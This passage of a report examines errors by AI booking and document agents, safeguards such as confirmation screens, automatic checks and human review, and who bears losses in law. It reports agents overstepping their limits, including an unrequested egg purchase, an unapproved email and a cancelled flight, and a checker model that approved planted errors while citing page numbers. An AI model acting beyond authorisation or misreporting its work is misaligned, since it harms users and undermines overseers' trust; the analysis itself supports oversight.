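The error was discovered when the letter arrived. Adé's lawyer asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. Powell doesn't report a final decision, so it is unclear whether the refusal has been fully reversed. The error also took up Adé's time and caused her worry, and she may have had to pay legal fees.

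According to the Toronto Star's report, quoted by the Slashdot user haroldbasset in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, the letter carried a disclaimer that generative AI had helped process the application, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that AI had neither made nor recommended the decision. The department also insisted that a human officer had decided the case.

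That may be true, but an officer who makes the decision personally can still get it wrong by relying on a false summary. In this case, a biomedical researcher was described as a builder of robot panels, which suggests that the officer did not compare the summary with the application.

The AI probably played a role, but this is unproven. Adé's lawyer said the system had "hallucinated", or made up, the job description, but he also said he would love to see what the officer saw. The duties are specific and consistent with one another, so they could have come from another applicant's file or a standard description of a different occupation. In that case, the software might have retrieved the wrong text, or a staff member might have mixed up the documents. The department's record of what the AI received and produced could settle the matter, but neither account includes it.

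### Who bears the harm and when they find out

| Case | Who bore most of the harm | How the error came to light | Was it undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's eggs | The user | A card alert, within minutes | Not reported |
| Instinct's cancelled flight | The user | Not reported | Not reported |
| Instinct's restaurant booking | The user | Not reported | No refund reported |
| Instinct and Resy | The user | Presumably the suspension itself | The suspension was temporary |
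| AURA | Passengers | Changed flights, the same day | Yes for Hallberg; not reported for Thiessen |
| Xerox scanners | Anyone who relied on a scan | An implausible room size, after about eight years | Only for new scans |
| ICE's résumé tool | Possibly the public, as well as the recruits | ICE's own discovery, during or soon after the hiring surge | Partly, by recalling recruits |
| Adé's refusal | The applicant | The refusal letter | File reopened; result not reported |

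In the Operator and Instinct cases, the person who used the agent also suffered the loss. Such users know what they asked for, so they can recognise a wrong result immediately, and they are likely to see it because card companies, airlines and restaurants send alerts and confirmations. The known losses are small ($31 and $200), although the cancelled flight could have cost much more.

In the document cases, an organisation chose the software and other people suffered much of the harm. Adé didn't choose the immigration department's AI and couldn't see what it had written about her. She discovered the false duties only because the letter listed them. If the letter had said only that her experience was insufficient, she might have assumed that the officer had applied a rule strictly, and her lawyer would have had much less to challenge.

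The consequences are also harder to reverse or to measure in money. A bank refund removes most of the harm of a wrong charge, but retraining an ICE recruit doesn't undo an arrest the recruit has already handled badly.

Errors seem to come to light soonest, whether they are in bookings or documents, when the affected person can see the record, knows what it should contain and has a reason to object. AURA's passengers hadn't asked for the software, but they noticed quickly because they were travelling that day and could see their new flights. Adé met all three conditions once she had the letter. A company that pays a misread invoice bears its own loss, as the reporter with the eggs did, but may take months to discover it. The ICE recruits may have known that they were on the wrong course but had little reason to say so.

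The costs can also shift to another party after the error is discovered. A user may dispute a charge, and a tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare. The table therefore shows only who was harmed initially.

The reported cases can't show that document errors generally take longer to find, because document errors that are corrected quickly, such as an invoice a clerk fixes the same morning, are almost absent from the public record. Errors that nobody has found are missing altogether, and most of those may well be in documents.

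### Why the cases can't give an error rate

The number of reported cases depends on three quantities:

reported cases = jobs done × error rate × share of errors that become public

Even when the number of jobs is roughly known, the error rate can't be calculated without knowing what share of errors becomes public. For example, by late September 2026, Instinct was handling transactions at a rate of more than $1 billion a year, about half of them for travel, according to Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), an interview with its founder in a Chinese technology publication. Assuming an average of $200 per transaction, close to the average purchase through Meta's Muse, that would be about 14,000 transactions a day, or 420,000 a month.

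Suppose three errors from such a month became public. If those were the only errors, the error rate would be 1 in 140,000. If only 1 in 1,000 errors became public, the assistant would have made 3,000 errors, or about 100 a day, and the rate would be about 0.7%. Three public errors are therefore consistent with both an extremely reliable assistant and a much less reliable one.

The number of jobs is uncertain too. Huxiu reports that the number of users had recently been growing by 10% to 11% a day. At 10%, it grows about 17-fold in 30 days, so Instinct may have handled only a small fraction of 420,000 transactions in the month before the complaints appeared. A rise in complaints during the autumn could also reflect more users rather than a less reliable assistant.

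Errors are also more likely to get public attention when they happen to people with an audience. The egg order happened to a newspaper reporter, AURA's best-known complaints came from a columnist and a media consultant, and the Resy user was apparently a venture capitalist. Someone with 50 followers who loses $200 may get the money back from a card company or give up, leaving no public record.

Incident databases share this bias because they rely on press reports. The AI Incident Database, for example, normally requires an outside report before it lists an incident. Its *Incident 1674* (2026), based on a single TechCrunch article, records that Instinct sent a harmless email from the account of Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, without checking with her. She disconnected Instinct from her email, and the company behind it later said it had made changes to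 prevent some actions.

Details of a case can also change from one database to another. The AI Incident Database describes one unapproved email and lists a separate complaint that, after a user disconnected its access to Google, Instinct summarised emails it had kept. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, combines the two. It describes several emails sent without consent and continued access to inboxes after users had revoked it, which is a different fault from keeping old emails. Someone who counted entries in both databases could also count the same events twice.

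Reported cases are much better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The well-documented egg order proves that Operator could buy something without asking, even though OpenAI had trained it to ask. OpenAI's own test, which found 13 errors in 100 tasks, is more informative about how often errors happened, despite its small size.

Explanations for these errors are often incomplete. The reporter had his conversation with Operator, his receipt and a reply from OpenAI, but still couldn't determine why Operator had placed the order. The only public account of the cancelled flight is one user's description. A log of the agent's tool calls could show whether the agent chose a cancel button or a tool for looking up terms cancelled the flight by mistake, and those faults would need different repairs.

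Measuring an error rate requires checking records whether or not anyone complained about them. Among these cases, ICE's manual review of new hires' résumés comes closest to doing this. If ICE published how many résumés it reviewed and how many recruits the tool had misplaced, readers could calculate an error rate for that group. The two officials who described the case didn't know how many recruits the error had affected.

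## Tests of safeguards: confirmation, automatic checks, human review and undoing

Confirmation comes before the write action, automatic checks and human review come before or soon after it, and undoing comes once the error has reached another system. Each safeguard catches only some of the four kinds of error: misread preferences, misread data, unauthorised actions and false reports.

### The approval step in ChatGPT Wallet

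OpenAI built a confirmation step into ChatGPT Wallet, the payment feature it launched on November 13, 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) calls it the first wallet to both require a security check for every purchase and hide the user's real card details from the agent. US Pro subscribers got it first, through Dots.

A purchase goes through these steps, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*:

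1. The user adds a card, which only has to happen once.
2. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The user approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the agent may buy.
4. The payment network issues a token, a stand-in for the card with its own number, security code and expiry date, and the agent pays with that.

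This should work well against unauthorised purchases, since the agent can't produce the user's fingerprint, but it protects only payments made through Wallet. Operator bought the $31 eggs with a card saved in the reporter's grocery account, so a wallet with a fingerprint check would not by itself have stopped the purchase. Cancelling a flight requires no payment, so preventing mistaken cancellations would need a different confirmation.

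A user's approval also doesn't guarantee that the order will go through. Constantin reports that OpenAI warns that shops' fraud systems may decline or cancel legitimate purchases by agents. A traveller who approved a ticket may assume she has one, so the agent still has to check the order afterwards and report the result correctly.

OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A $500 limit would stop an agent from buying a $4,000 ticket, but not from buying a $400 ticket to the wrong city.

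### How a confirmation screen can hide the mistake

Suppose a traveller wants to go to Portland, Maine, and the agent chooses a flight to Portland, Oregon. It then asks her to approve "Round trip to Portland, Friday to Sunday, $400". Every word is true and matches her request, so she approves it with her fingerprint. The agent misread the ambiguous word "Portland" and then repeated it on the screen. The fingerprint is evidence that she approved the purchase, but not that she and the agent meant the same place.

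The screen can also omit the detail that matters. If the agent has lost her request for "nothing too early", it is unlikely to flag a 5:50 a.m. departure. She can compare a price on the screen with her budget, but she has to remember the missing condition herself. On an invoice from a British supplier, 03/04 normally means April 3. If the agent misreads it and the screen shows only "Due date: March 4", the clerk can't see the mistake.

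A better confirmation screen would take its details from the seller's offer instead of the agent's summary, though the user would still have to read it. It would show "Portland, Oregon (PDX), Friday, December 11, departs 5:50 a.m." next to the traveller's original request, and list what the agent assumed. For an invoice, it would show the relevant part of the scan next to each value.

### What people notice when they approve

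OpenAI's estimate that confirmations cut Operator's risk from mistakes by about 90% depends on how many errors users catch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) examined how well people catch errors in three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When the display listed the agent's steps and summaries, participants missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, similar to the better screen described above. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve.

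That combination is worrying because a more confident user has less reason to look again. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people who did programming tasks with an agent. The agent's output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong without triggering a warning. Participants who missed these silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some saw the evidence but misinterpreted it. In an earlier study of 12 users, people accepted plausible results without checking them thoroughly, and realised this only in retrospect.

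Travellers have an advantage over these participants because they know where they want to go, whereas judging a program takes skill. But travellers may spend only a few seconds on the screen. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied booking more directly. Its 248 participants worked with agents on six everyday tasks in a simulation, including flight bookings and credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and users could be involved at both stages. This worked well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary, but plans that merely looked plausible easily misled them.

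Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted checkpoints before the end of a job because, with only a final confirmation, they had to search the whole history for the step that had gone wrong. But more frequent confirmations don't necessarily solve the problem. One participant said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." People accepted fewer confirmations when the agent was accurate. For a flight, two are probably enough, one after the agent has chosen a city, date and time limit, and another just before it pays.

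### Checks against printed totals

Fatigue and overconfidence don't affect automatic checks. Many documents contain figures that have to agree with one another, so software can test an agent's reading without being given the right answer.

Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, did this with the 2020–21 finances of the Indian state of Karnataka, which fill seven volumes and 1,054 pages. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read each page as an image. It also received the data from the page before, because many tables run over several pages. A program then made two kinds of check:

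- Do the items under a heading add up to the printed total? Of 1,634 such checks, 80% passed.
- Does a total come out the same when the agent reads it from two different tables? Of 677 such checks, 96% passed.

In total, 1,952 of the 2,311 checks (84%) passed. Clerks can also use a failed check to see where to look. For example, one total on page 3 of the first volume failed in two of its four columns, so only those two needed attention.

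The 84% measures consistency, not accuracy, because Aggarwal and colleagues had no correct copy of the data to check the figures against. One misread item can make a whole group of otherwise correct figures fail, and a group can pass with wrong figures in it, as the invented budget below shows.

| Item | On the page | One digit misread | Two amounts swapped | Last year's column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
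| Salaries | 420 | 480 | 420 | 400 |
| Travel | 60 | 60 | 120 | 55 |
| Rent | 120 | 120 | 60 | 115 |
| Total | 600 | 600 | 600 | 570 |
| Do the items add up? | Yes | No (660) | Yes | Yes |

The swap doubles the travel budget but leaves the sum at 600, so neither checking the sum nor comparing it with the total in another table would reveal the error. Comparing the totals would catch figures taken from last year's column (570 against 600), unless the agent had used the wrong column in both tables.

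Checking the arithmetic does little to catch booking errors, since the fare and taxes add up correctly even on a ticket to the wrong Portland. Other fixed rules help more. If the traveller picks her airport and dates from a menu, software can compare them with the order before the agent pays. It can also block any purchase that has no approval on record. When an agent reports that it has cancelled a hotel room, the software can check the reservation and catch a false report that the traveller would otherwise believe. All of these rules require a definite value to compare, so software can't enforce "nothing too early" until somebody sets a time.

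### A second model as checker

Another model can check values that can't be checked with a sum or a rule. Two studies from 2025 tested this and got very different results, partly because the checking model had a different task in each.

In *Relational Deep Dive*, Chao, Guan and colleagues (2025) had an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, fill in tables from text documents. They trained a small classifier on the numbers produced by each of the model's layers to estimate whether the value the model had just extracted was wrong. In the simplest version, a majority vote of the classifiers decides whether the value is wrong. The best version also treats disagreement between the classifiers as a warning, and sends suspicious values to a person.

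The votes therefore come from many small classifiers applied to one model's internal workings, not from several independent readers of the document. A committee of stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, can label the classifiers' training examples, and these labels worked almost as well as human ones.

The table shows the share of values that were right before and after correction.

| Documents | Before | After |
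|---|---|---|
| Spider (text generated from database rows) | 93.8% | 99.3% |
| Bird (text generated from database rows) | 94.9% | 99.4% |
| Galois (company and football data) | 87.3% | 98.9% |
| US medical device filings | 96.5% | 99.0% |
| Legal contracts | 66.1% | 98.3% |

Chao and colleagues say this cut errors to below 1%, but 1.1% of the Galois values and 1.7% of the contract values were still wrong. Much of the improvement on contracts came from splitting them into sections, since most were too long for the model to read at once.

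Users can choose how many errors the system should catch, but catching more takes more review time. On the Spider documents, reaching 97.5% accuracy required reviewing 9.2% of the data, and reaching 99.8% required reviewing 31%.

These results depend on the reviewer correcting the flagged values. On Spider, the process removed about 5.5 of the original 6.2 errors per 100 values. If the reviewer had fixed only 80% of the flagged errors, another 1.1 errors per 100 values would have remained, and accuracy would have been about 98.2% instead of 99.3%.

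The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't get when they use a closed model over the internet. Its guarantee about the share of errors caught assumes that new documents resemble the 150 examples used to calibrate it, so errors on an invoice with an unfamiliar layout could go undetected. GPT-5 wrote the Spider and Bird documents, so they had none of the faded print of a real scan.

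Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, ran a much simpler test. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten documents on health and urban planning, along with data a researcher had extracted from them, and asked it to review the data. They then planted errors and asked again, adding instructions to compare the data carefully with the documents.

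The model accepted nine of the ten wrong publication dates and all seven wrong descriptions of a policy's objective. The researchers had also swapped the contents of two columns and of several rows, which put wrong text in 40 cells. The model flagged none of these cells and cited page numbers as the source of the misplaced text. It flagged one of four random sentences that didn't belong. By the researchers' count, it found 2 of 39 planted errors.

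The checker also proposed 15 changes to the citation details in the original data, which a second person had found to be free of significant errors. Only four of those changes might have added value. A checker like this would waste a clerk's time on good entries and approve bad ones with a convincing page reference.

The trial used one model in autumn 2024, and each request covered five documents. A current model that checked one value at a time would probably do much better. The more lasting lesson is to test any checker with planted errors before relying on it, because the user can't tell from a confident report how many errors it missed.

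A second model may also do better if it extracts the value without seeing the first answer. Software can then compare the two answers, and swapped columns would show up as mismatches. The comparison misses an error if both models make it. Suppose each of two models misreads 2% of dates. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on at most 4 dates in 10,000. If half of their errors are shared, they will agree on a wrong date about 100 times in 10,000. The second figure may be more realistic for some text, because all four models in Su and colleagues' test read "cirto" as "Grito".

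The checker needs the user's original messages to verify a booking, and it also needs the airline's record to detect a false report. If it sees only the first agent's summary, it can judge whether the summary is consistent but not whether it is true.

### People who review AI output

Checkers of every kind pass doubtful cases to people, who are prone to automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Research in aviation found two forms: people overlooked problems the system hadn't flagged, and they followed its advice when it was wrong.

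Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured this on a task much like checking a form. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Participants had to decide whether the statement above each table, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", was correct. The researchers had in fact chosen the values themselves to control the errors.

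People caught some types of error more often than others. The last column applies these rates to the earlier example of 1,000 invoices, assuming that 182 of them contain one error each.

| Type of error | Share caught | Faulty invoices left, out of 182 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | 33 |
| A real value from the wrong row or column | About 77% | 42 |
| A value that breaks the task's rules | 31% | 126 |

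People did worst when they had to understand the rules, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. A clerk checking a benefit claim could have the same problem, seeing that the income on the form matches the database but not noticing that the form asked for income after tax.

Participants who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one rejected fewer values and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who had taken part. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help. Participants with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

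These catch rates could be too high for an office, because four of the seven values in the tables used for scoring were wrong, while a clerk may check a hundred correct invoices before meeting a faulty one and could easily stop looking closely. They could also be too low, because the participants were online workers with no stake in the data. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine, the evidence of bias was much weaker in those with similar participants and tasks.

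*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) supports the more hopeful view. It examined requests for default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers working alone were less accurate than the AI on every legal requirement. When the AI assisted them, they caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations, and it prevented more errors than it caused. On most requirements, reviewers with the AI's help did better than the AI alone.

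Human review is worth having, but knowing that a person checked the work is of little use without knowing what share of errors reviewers catch. An officer reportedly verified the text in Kémy Adé's immigration file, yet it still described a job she had never done. A company can measure how well its reviewers do by adding a few known errors to their queue each week. However, only the traveller can spot a misread preference.

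### Holds and protection against duplicate orders

Where an airline allows it, an agent can make some errors cheaper to fix, even before anyone notices them, by holding a seat for some hours or days without paying. The hold lapses if the traveller doesn't confirm in time. If the agent instead buys a ticket with free cancellation, a traveller who does nothing keeps the wrong ticket.

Whether the agent should place a hold or buy the ticket depends on how often it is wrong and how often the traveller checks. Suppose she fails to check the booking in time on 30% of trips, and a lapsed hold costs her $30 because the fare has risen. Holds then cost an average of $9 per trip. If the agent buys a $400 ticket and is wrong 5% of the time, the errors she doesn't catch in time cost an average of 0.3 × 0.05 × $400 = $6 per trip, so buying is cheaper. If the agent is wrong 10% of the time, they cost $12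 and a hold is cheaper. A hold may also guarantee the seat but not the price.

To prevent duplicate orders, the agent's software attaches a unique code, called an idempotency key, to each order. If the connection fails and the agent sends the order again with the same key, the seller's system returns the result of the first order instead of creating a second one. An agent that mistakes "in process" for a failure can then try again without buying two tickets.

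The software has to use the same key for every attempt at the purchase the user wanted. If it creates a new key when the agent retries, the seller will treat the retry as a separate order. The key also works only within one seller's system, so an agent that gets no answer from an airline and turns to a travel agency can still buy the trip twice. Nor does the key prevent the agent from placing a wrong order.

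### Software that reverses an agent's actions

Software may be able to reverse an action after it has taken effect. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a system for this in *GoEX*. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to approve a proposal, so the agent should act first and then let the user keep or undo the result. In the Portland case, the traveller might miss the wrong city on a confirmation screen but notice it when a flight to Oregon appears in her calendar.

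GoEX can restore an earlier version of a file and hold database changes open until the user accepts them. For an outside service, a language model generates a call that reverses the original one, such as deleting a message after sending it. Where no reversal exists, the system relies on limiting what the agent may do. The paper presents a design and a prototype, so it doesn't establish how often such reversals would work on real bookings. The model can also generate the wrong reversal, for example one that cancels the traveller's other reservation.

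*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies Garcia-Molina and Salem's compensating transactions, which undo completed steps, to teams of agents. It records each step and its dependencies, and uses separate agents to validate the results. In planning problems with disruptions, SagaLLM did better than models working alone, which often broke constraints or failed to recover. Unlike changing a plan, cancelling a real hotel booking may incur a fee. A ticket to the wrong city would also remain booked unless a validating agent detected the mistake.

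A reversal can also damage other people's work, as Waghmare and Sufi found in 2026 when restoring a saved file erased a second writer's changes. Undo software should therefore check whether anyone has changed the record since the agent did, and reverse only the agent's change. For the benefit applicant whose income was recorded as $12,500, that means correcting only the income field, keeping the new address that a clerk entered afterwards, and sending the corrected figure to every office that copied the old one.

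## Who pays under statutes, rulings and contracts

When an AI agent books a $400 non-refundable ticket to the wrong Portland, who bears the loss depends largely on who provided the agent. If the airline did, the traveller can argue that a company is responsible for the software it offers its customers. If the traveller chose the agent herself, the airline has little reason to refund her, because it only filled the order it received.

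### When the seller's software is wrong

The best-known ruling against a seller is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied for the lower fare within a week, but Air Canada refused.

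Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt wrong information, but Moffatt chose and paid for the flights. The tribunal therefore treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relies on it. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

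Moffatt asked for $880. The tribunal calculated that both tickets would have cost $979.48 at the bereavement fare, including taxes, and awarded $650.88, the difference between that and what Moffatt had paid. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

The award was meant to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Suppose an airline's agent wrongly describes a $400 ticket as refundable. A traveller who would otherwise have stayed at home has lost $400. The false statement cost nothing to a traveller who would have bought the same ticket anyway because it was the only flight that day.

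A booking agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it makes the purchase itself. If a traveller types "Portland, Maine" and the airline's agent issues a ticket to Portland, Oregon, she can argue that she never agreed to buy that ticket, and her message is good evidence. Her case is much weaker if she typed only "Portland" and then approved a screen that named Oregon.

*Moffatt* has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it isn't a court decision. The tribunal also never decided whether the contract terms Air Canada relied on could have protected it, because the airline failed to produce them. In the United States, the Airline Deregulation Act protects airlines, but not hotels or shops, from many state-law claims about fares and services. Passengers can still sue an airline for breaking its own promises.

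### Contracts that no human has read

The main US law on purchases by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act's official comments, such a program is a tool, and whoever uses it is generally responsible for the results.

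Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed what they did. A program can also form a contract with a person. According to the comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. The traveller therefore can't get out of the purchase just by showing that she never saw the ticket before her assistant bought it.

Section 10 gives people a way out of some mistakes. An individual can undo the effect of an error if all of these conditions hold:

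- The individual made the error while dealing with another person's software.
- The software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it.
- On learning of the error, the individual promptly tells the other party.
- The individual takes reasonable steps to return what they received, or to destroy it if told to.
- The individual hasn't used it or benefited from it.

Suppose the traveller types December 12 instead of December 11 to the airline's agent, which issues the ticket at once. If she reports the mistake when she notices it that evening and gives up the ticket, she has a good claim to a refund under this section. The airline can't remove this right through its contract terms. But if it first shows her the date and asks her to confirm it, as the comments recommend, she loses the right even if she approves the screen without reading it.

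### The gap for errors by one's own agent

Now suppose the traveller gave her own assistant the correct date and it entered the wrong one. She didn't make the error, and the software that did wasn't the airline's. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, like versions in other states, keeps the wording that covers an error by an individual "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person". The official comments also limit the right to human error and leave most software errors to the general law of mistake.

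Under contract law, a buyer who alone was mistaken about something important can usually cancel only if she didn't bear the risk of the mistake. She must also show either that the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. An airline that receives a valid order for a flight to Oregon at the normal price has no reason to suspect a mistake.

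A lawyer could try to close the gap by arguing that if the assistant's purchase counts as the traveller's act, its mistake should count as hers too. That would be fair, but the comments limit the protection to human error. Section 10 also covers parties who have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. If only one party follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. An approval step such as ChatGPT Wallet's wouldn't be enough by itself, because the traveller and the airline would both have to agree to use it to catch errors.

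Proskauer mostly agrees that users bear the loss, since the Act seems to make them responsible by default. But the firm thinks section 10 may be relevant when an assistant misunderstands an instruction or makes something up, depending on the safeguards in place. In one of its examples, a user orders two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the assistant buys 101 two-packs. The pet shop might have reason to question an order for 202 boxes. In another, a user needs a hotel for a conference in lower Manhattan, and the assistant books a cheaper one in Queens. The hotel has no reason to question the booking, so the user would probably have to pay for the room.

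Proskauer also finds a weakness in the idea that intention comes from "programming and use", since the developer programs the assistant and the customer uses it. A developer could build an assistant that favours the developer's commercial partners. This is a realistic concern, because models readily recommended sponsored flights when their operator encouraged it. Even so, an airline that didn't know about the arrangement could reasonably expect to keep the fare, and the traveller would have a better claim against the developer.

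The first obstacle to that claim is the developer's terms of service. Proskauer reports that the terms for early AI devices disclaimed responsibility for what the products did and asked users to cover claims arising from their use. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services*, a law firm's commentary on travel bookings, argues that what the company told customers and how it designed the confirmation also matter. For example, a company that advertises hands-free booking is less convincing when it relies on terms that tell the traveller to check every detail. The Federal Trade Commission has said that there is no AI exemption from existing law, so a misleading price or cancellation policy can break consumer protection rules even if no person wrote it.

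A refund may not cover the whole loss. In Morgan Lewis's example, an assistant books a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Rome. A last-minute replacement might cost three times as much. The firm recommends contracts that specify which errors qualify, how soon the traveller must report them, and whether the company will pay for the replacement. It expects providers to resist paying when the traveller approved an accurate confirmation without reading it.

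The table applies these rules to the $400 ticket. The answers are estimates because both firms offer commentary, not rulings. Federal airline law could also change some of the answers.

| What happened | What would probably decide it | Who probably loses the $400 |
|---|---|---|
| The airline's agent gave wrong refund terms, and the traveller relied on them | Misrepresentation, or the airline's own promise | The airline |
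| The traveller typed the wrong date to the airline's agent, which gave no chance to correct it | Section 10 | The airline, if she reports it promptly |
| She made the same slip but approved a screen showing the date | The contract and the law of mistake | The traveller |
| Her own assistant chose the wrong city | The law of mistake, then the developer's terms | The traveller, unless the developer pays |
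| Her own assistant bought a ticket when she asked only for prices | Whether she is responsible for a purchase she didn't request | Unclear |

A human agent who exceeds their instructions can still bind their employer if the employer made the agent appear to have authority. A traveller who gives an AI assistant her airline login and a saved card may have created the same impression, although courts developed that rule for human agents.

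### Cancelling the ticket

A traveller who notices the error quickly may not need a legal argument. US rules require airlines either to hold a seat at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or to let customers cancel within 24 hours without a penalty. The rule applies only to bookings made at least seven days before departure, and it doesn't bind online travel agencies, though many offer something similar. If an assistant books through an agency to save $5, the traveller could therefore lose her right to a $400 refund.

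A mistake about the date can also remove the protection. Suppose that on a Monday she asks for a flight "next Friday", meaning 11 days later. The rule would let her cancel that ticket. But if her assistant books the Friday of the same week, the flight is only four days away and the rule doesn't apply.

European consumers usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, so a user whose assistant orders the wrong headphones can normally send them back. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive excludes passenger transport from this right. It also excludes hotel rooms, car rentals, catering and leisure services booked for a specific date, because a seller may be unable to resell a room or table that a customer gives up at the last minute. A user whose assistant books the wrong flight or hotel therefore depends on the fare conditions or the seller's goodwill.

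One European protection does cover transport. A website must make clear, on the order button or in a similar way, that placing the order creates an obligation to pay. If it doesn't, the consumer isn't bound. But when an assistant clicks the button, the website may have complied fully without the traveller ever seeing the warning.

### Disputing the charge

A cardholder can also ask the bank to reverse a payment. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A traveller who told her assistant to buy a flight will struggle to show that the purchase was unauthorised just because the assistant chose the wrong city. Someone who asked only for a search, like the reporter whose assistant bought the $31 eggs, has a better case.

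Debit cards may offer less protection. A payment generally counts as authorised if the customer gave the card to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. These rules refer to persons, so it is unclear how they apply to software the customer has connected to an account.

The card networks have their own dispute rules. In June 2026, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, Jack Forestell, said that purchases by agents would follow essentially the same rules as any others (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*). Visa would ask whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. Forestell added that the approach might change if both had done their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem".

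The ticket to the wrong Portland is that kind of problem. The traveller meant to buy a ticket and the airline issued the one it was asked for, but the assistant had confused the two cities. Forestell said Visa was changing its payment tokens and the data it collects to prevent such cases, but this doesn't settle who pays when one happens. Better records could support the traveller's claim if they include her original request for Maine, or help the airline if they show only that she approved "Portland, $400" with her fingerprint.

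### United's ban on outside agents

United Airlines has tried to prevent these disputes by banning AI agents. On November 11, 2026, it added a clause to its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept when they buy a ticket. The clause prohibits using AI agents to make, change or service a ticket or to buy any other product (Schlappig, 2026, *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*). The ban covers software that acts wholly or partly on its own, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions".

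*United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open* (Southern, 2026) reports that United's updated terms ban AI agents that lack written permission but still let search engines index its public pages. Two days after the ban, Bot Mutiny's *United Bans AI Agents; OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) noted that United hadn't said whether the ban covered OpenAI's agent. United's definition is broad enough to include that agent, so the ban would apply unless OpenAI has permission.

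CBS News quotes United's two main reasons. Sharing a login with an outside assistant can expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases, account changes or use of frequent-flyer miles. Using an agent to check in could also break federal rules, such as the requirement that travellers personally confirm that their bags contain no banned items.

United also has commercial reasons for banning AI booking agents. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told CBS News that United doesn't want another powerful intermediary between itself and its customers, and that searches by bots cost airlines money. Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, attributes much the same reasoning to United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, but doesn't quote him directly.

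Customers have a reasonable case for being allowed to use agents. People have long let secretaries, relatives and travel agencies book for them, and an assistant can compare several airlines, which United has no reason to offer in its own app. The rule about bags concerns check-in, so an agent could book the flight and leave that question to the passenger. Limited logins and payment tokens would also reduce the security risk without a ban. United's concern about unintended changes is still justified, because Instinct cancelled a user's flight and airline staff have to handle the calls that result from such errors. Those risks seem to justify controls on logins and cancellations more than a ban that also covers purchases a customer has checked and approved.

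Airlines take different approaches to outside AI agents. Cross reports that Southwest has built a plugin that lets ChatGPT users browse its flights and reach its website, while Delta offers its own assistant and has no partnership that would let outside agents book directly. Under its website terms, American Airlines may deny a customer access if someone else makes a reservation for that customer that violates the terms.

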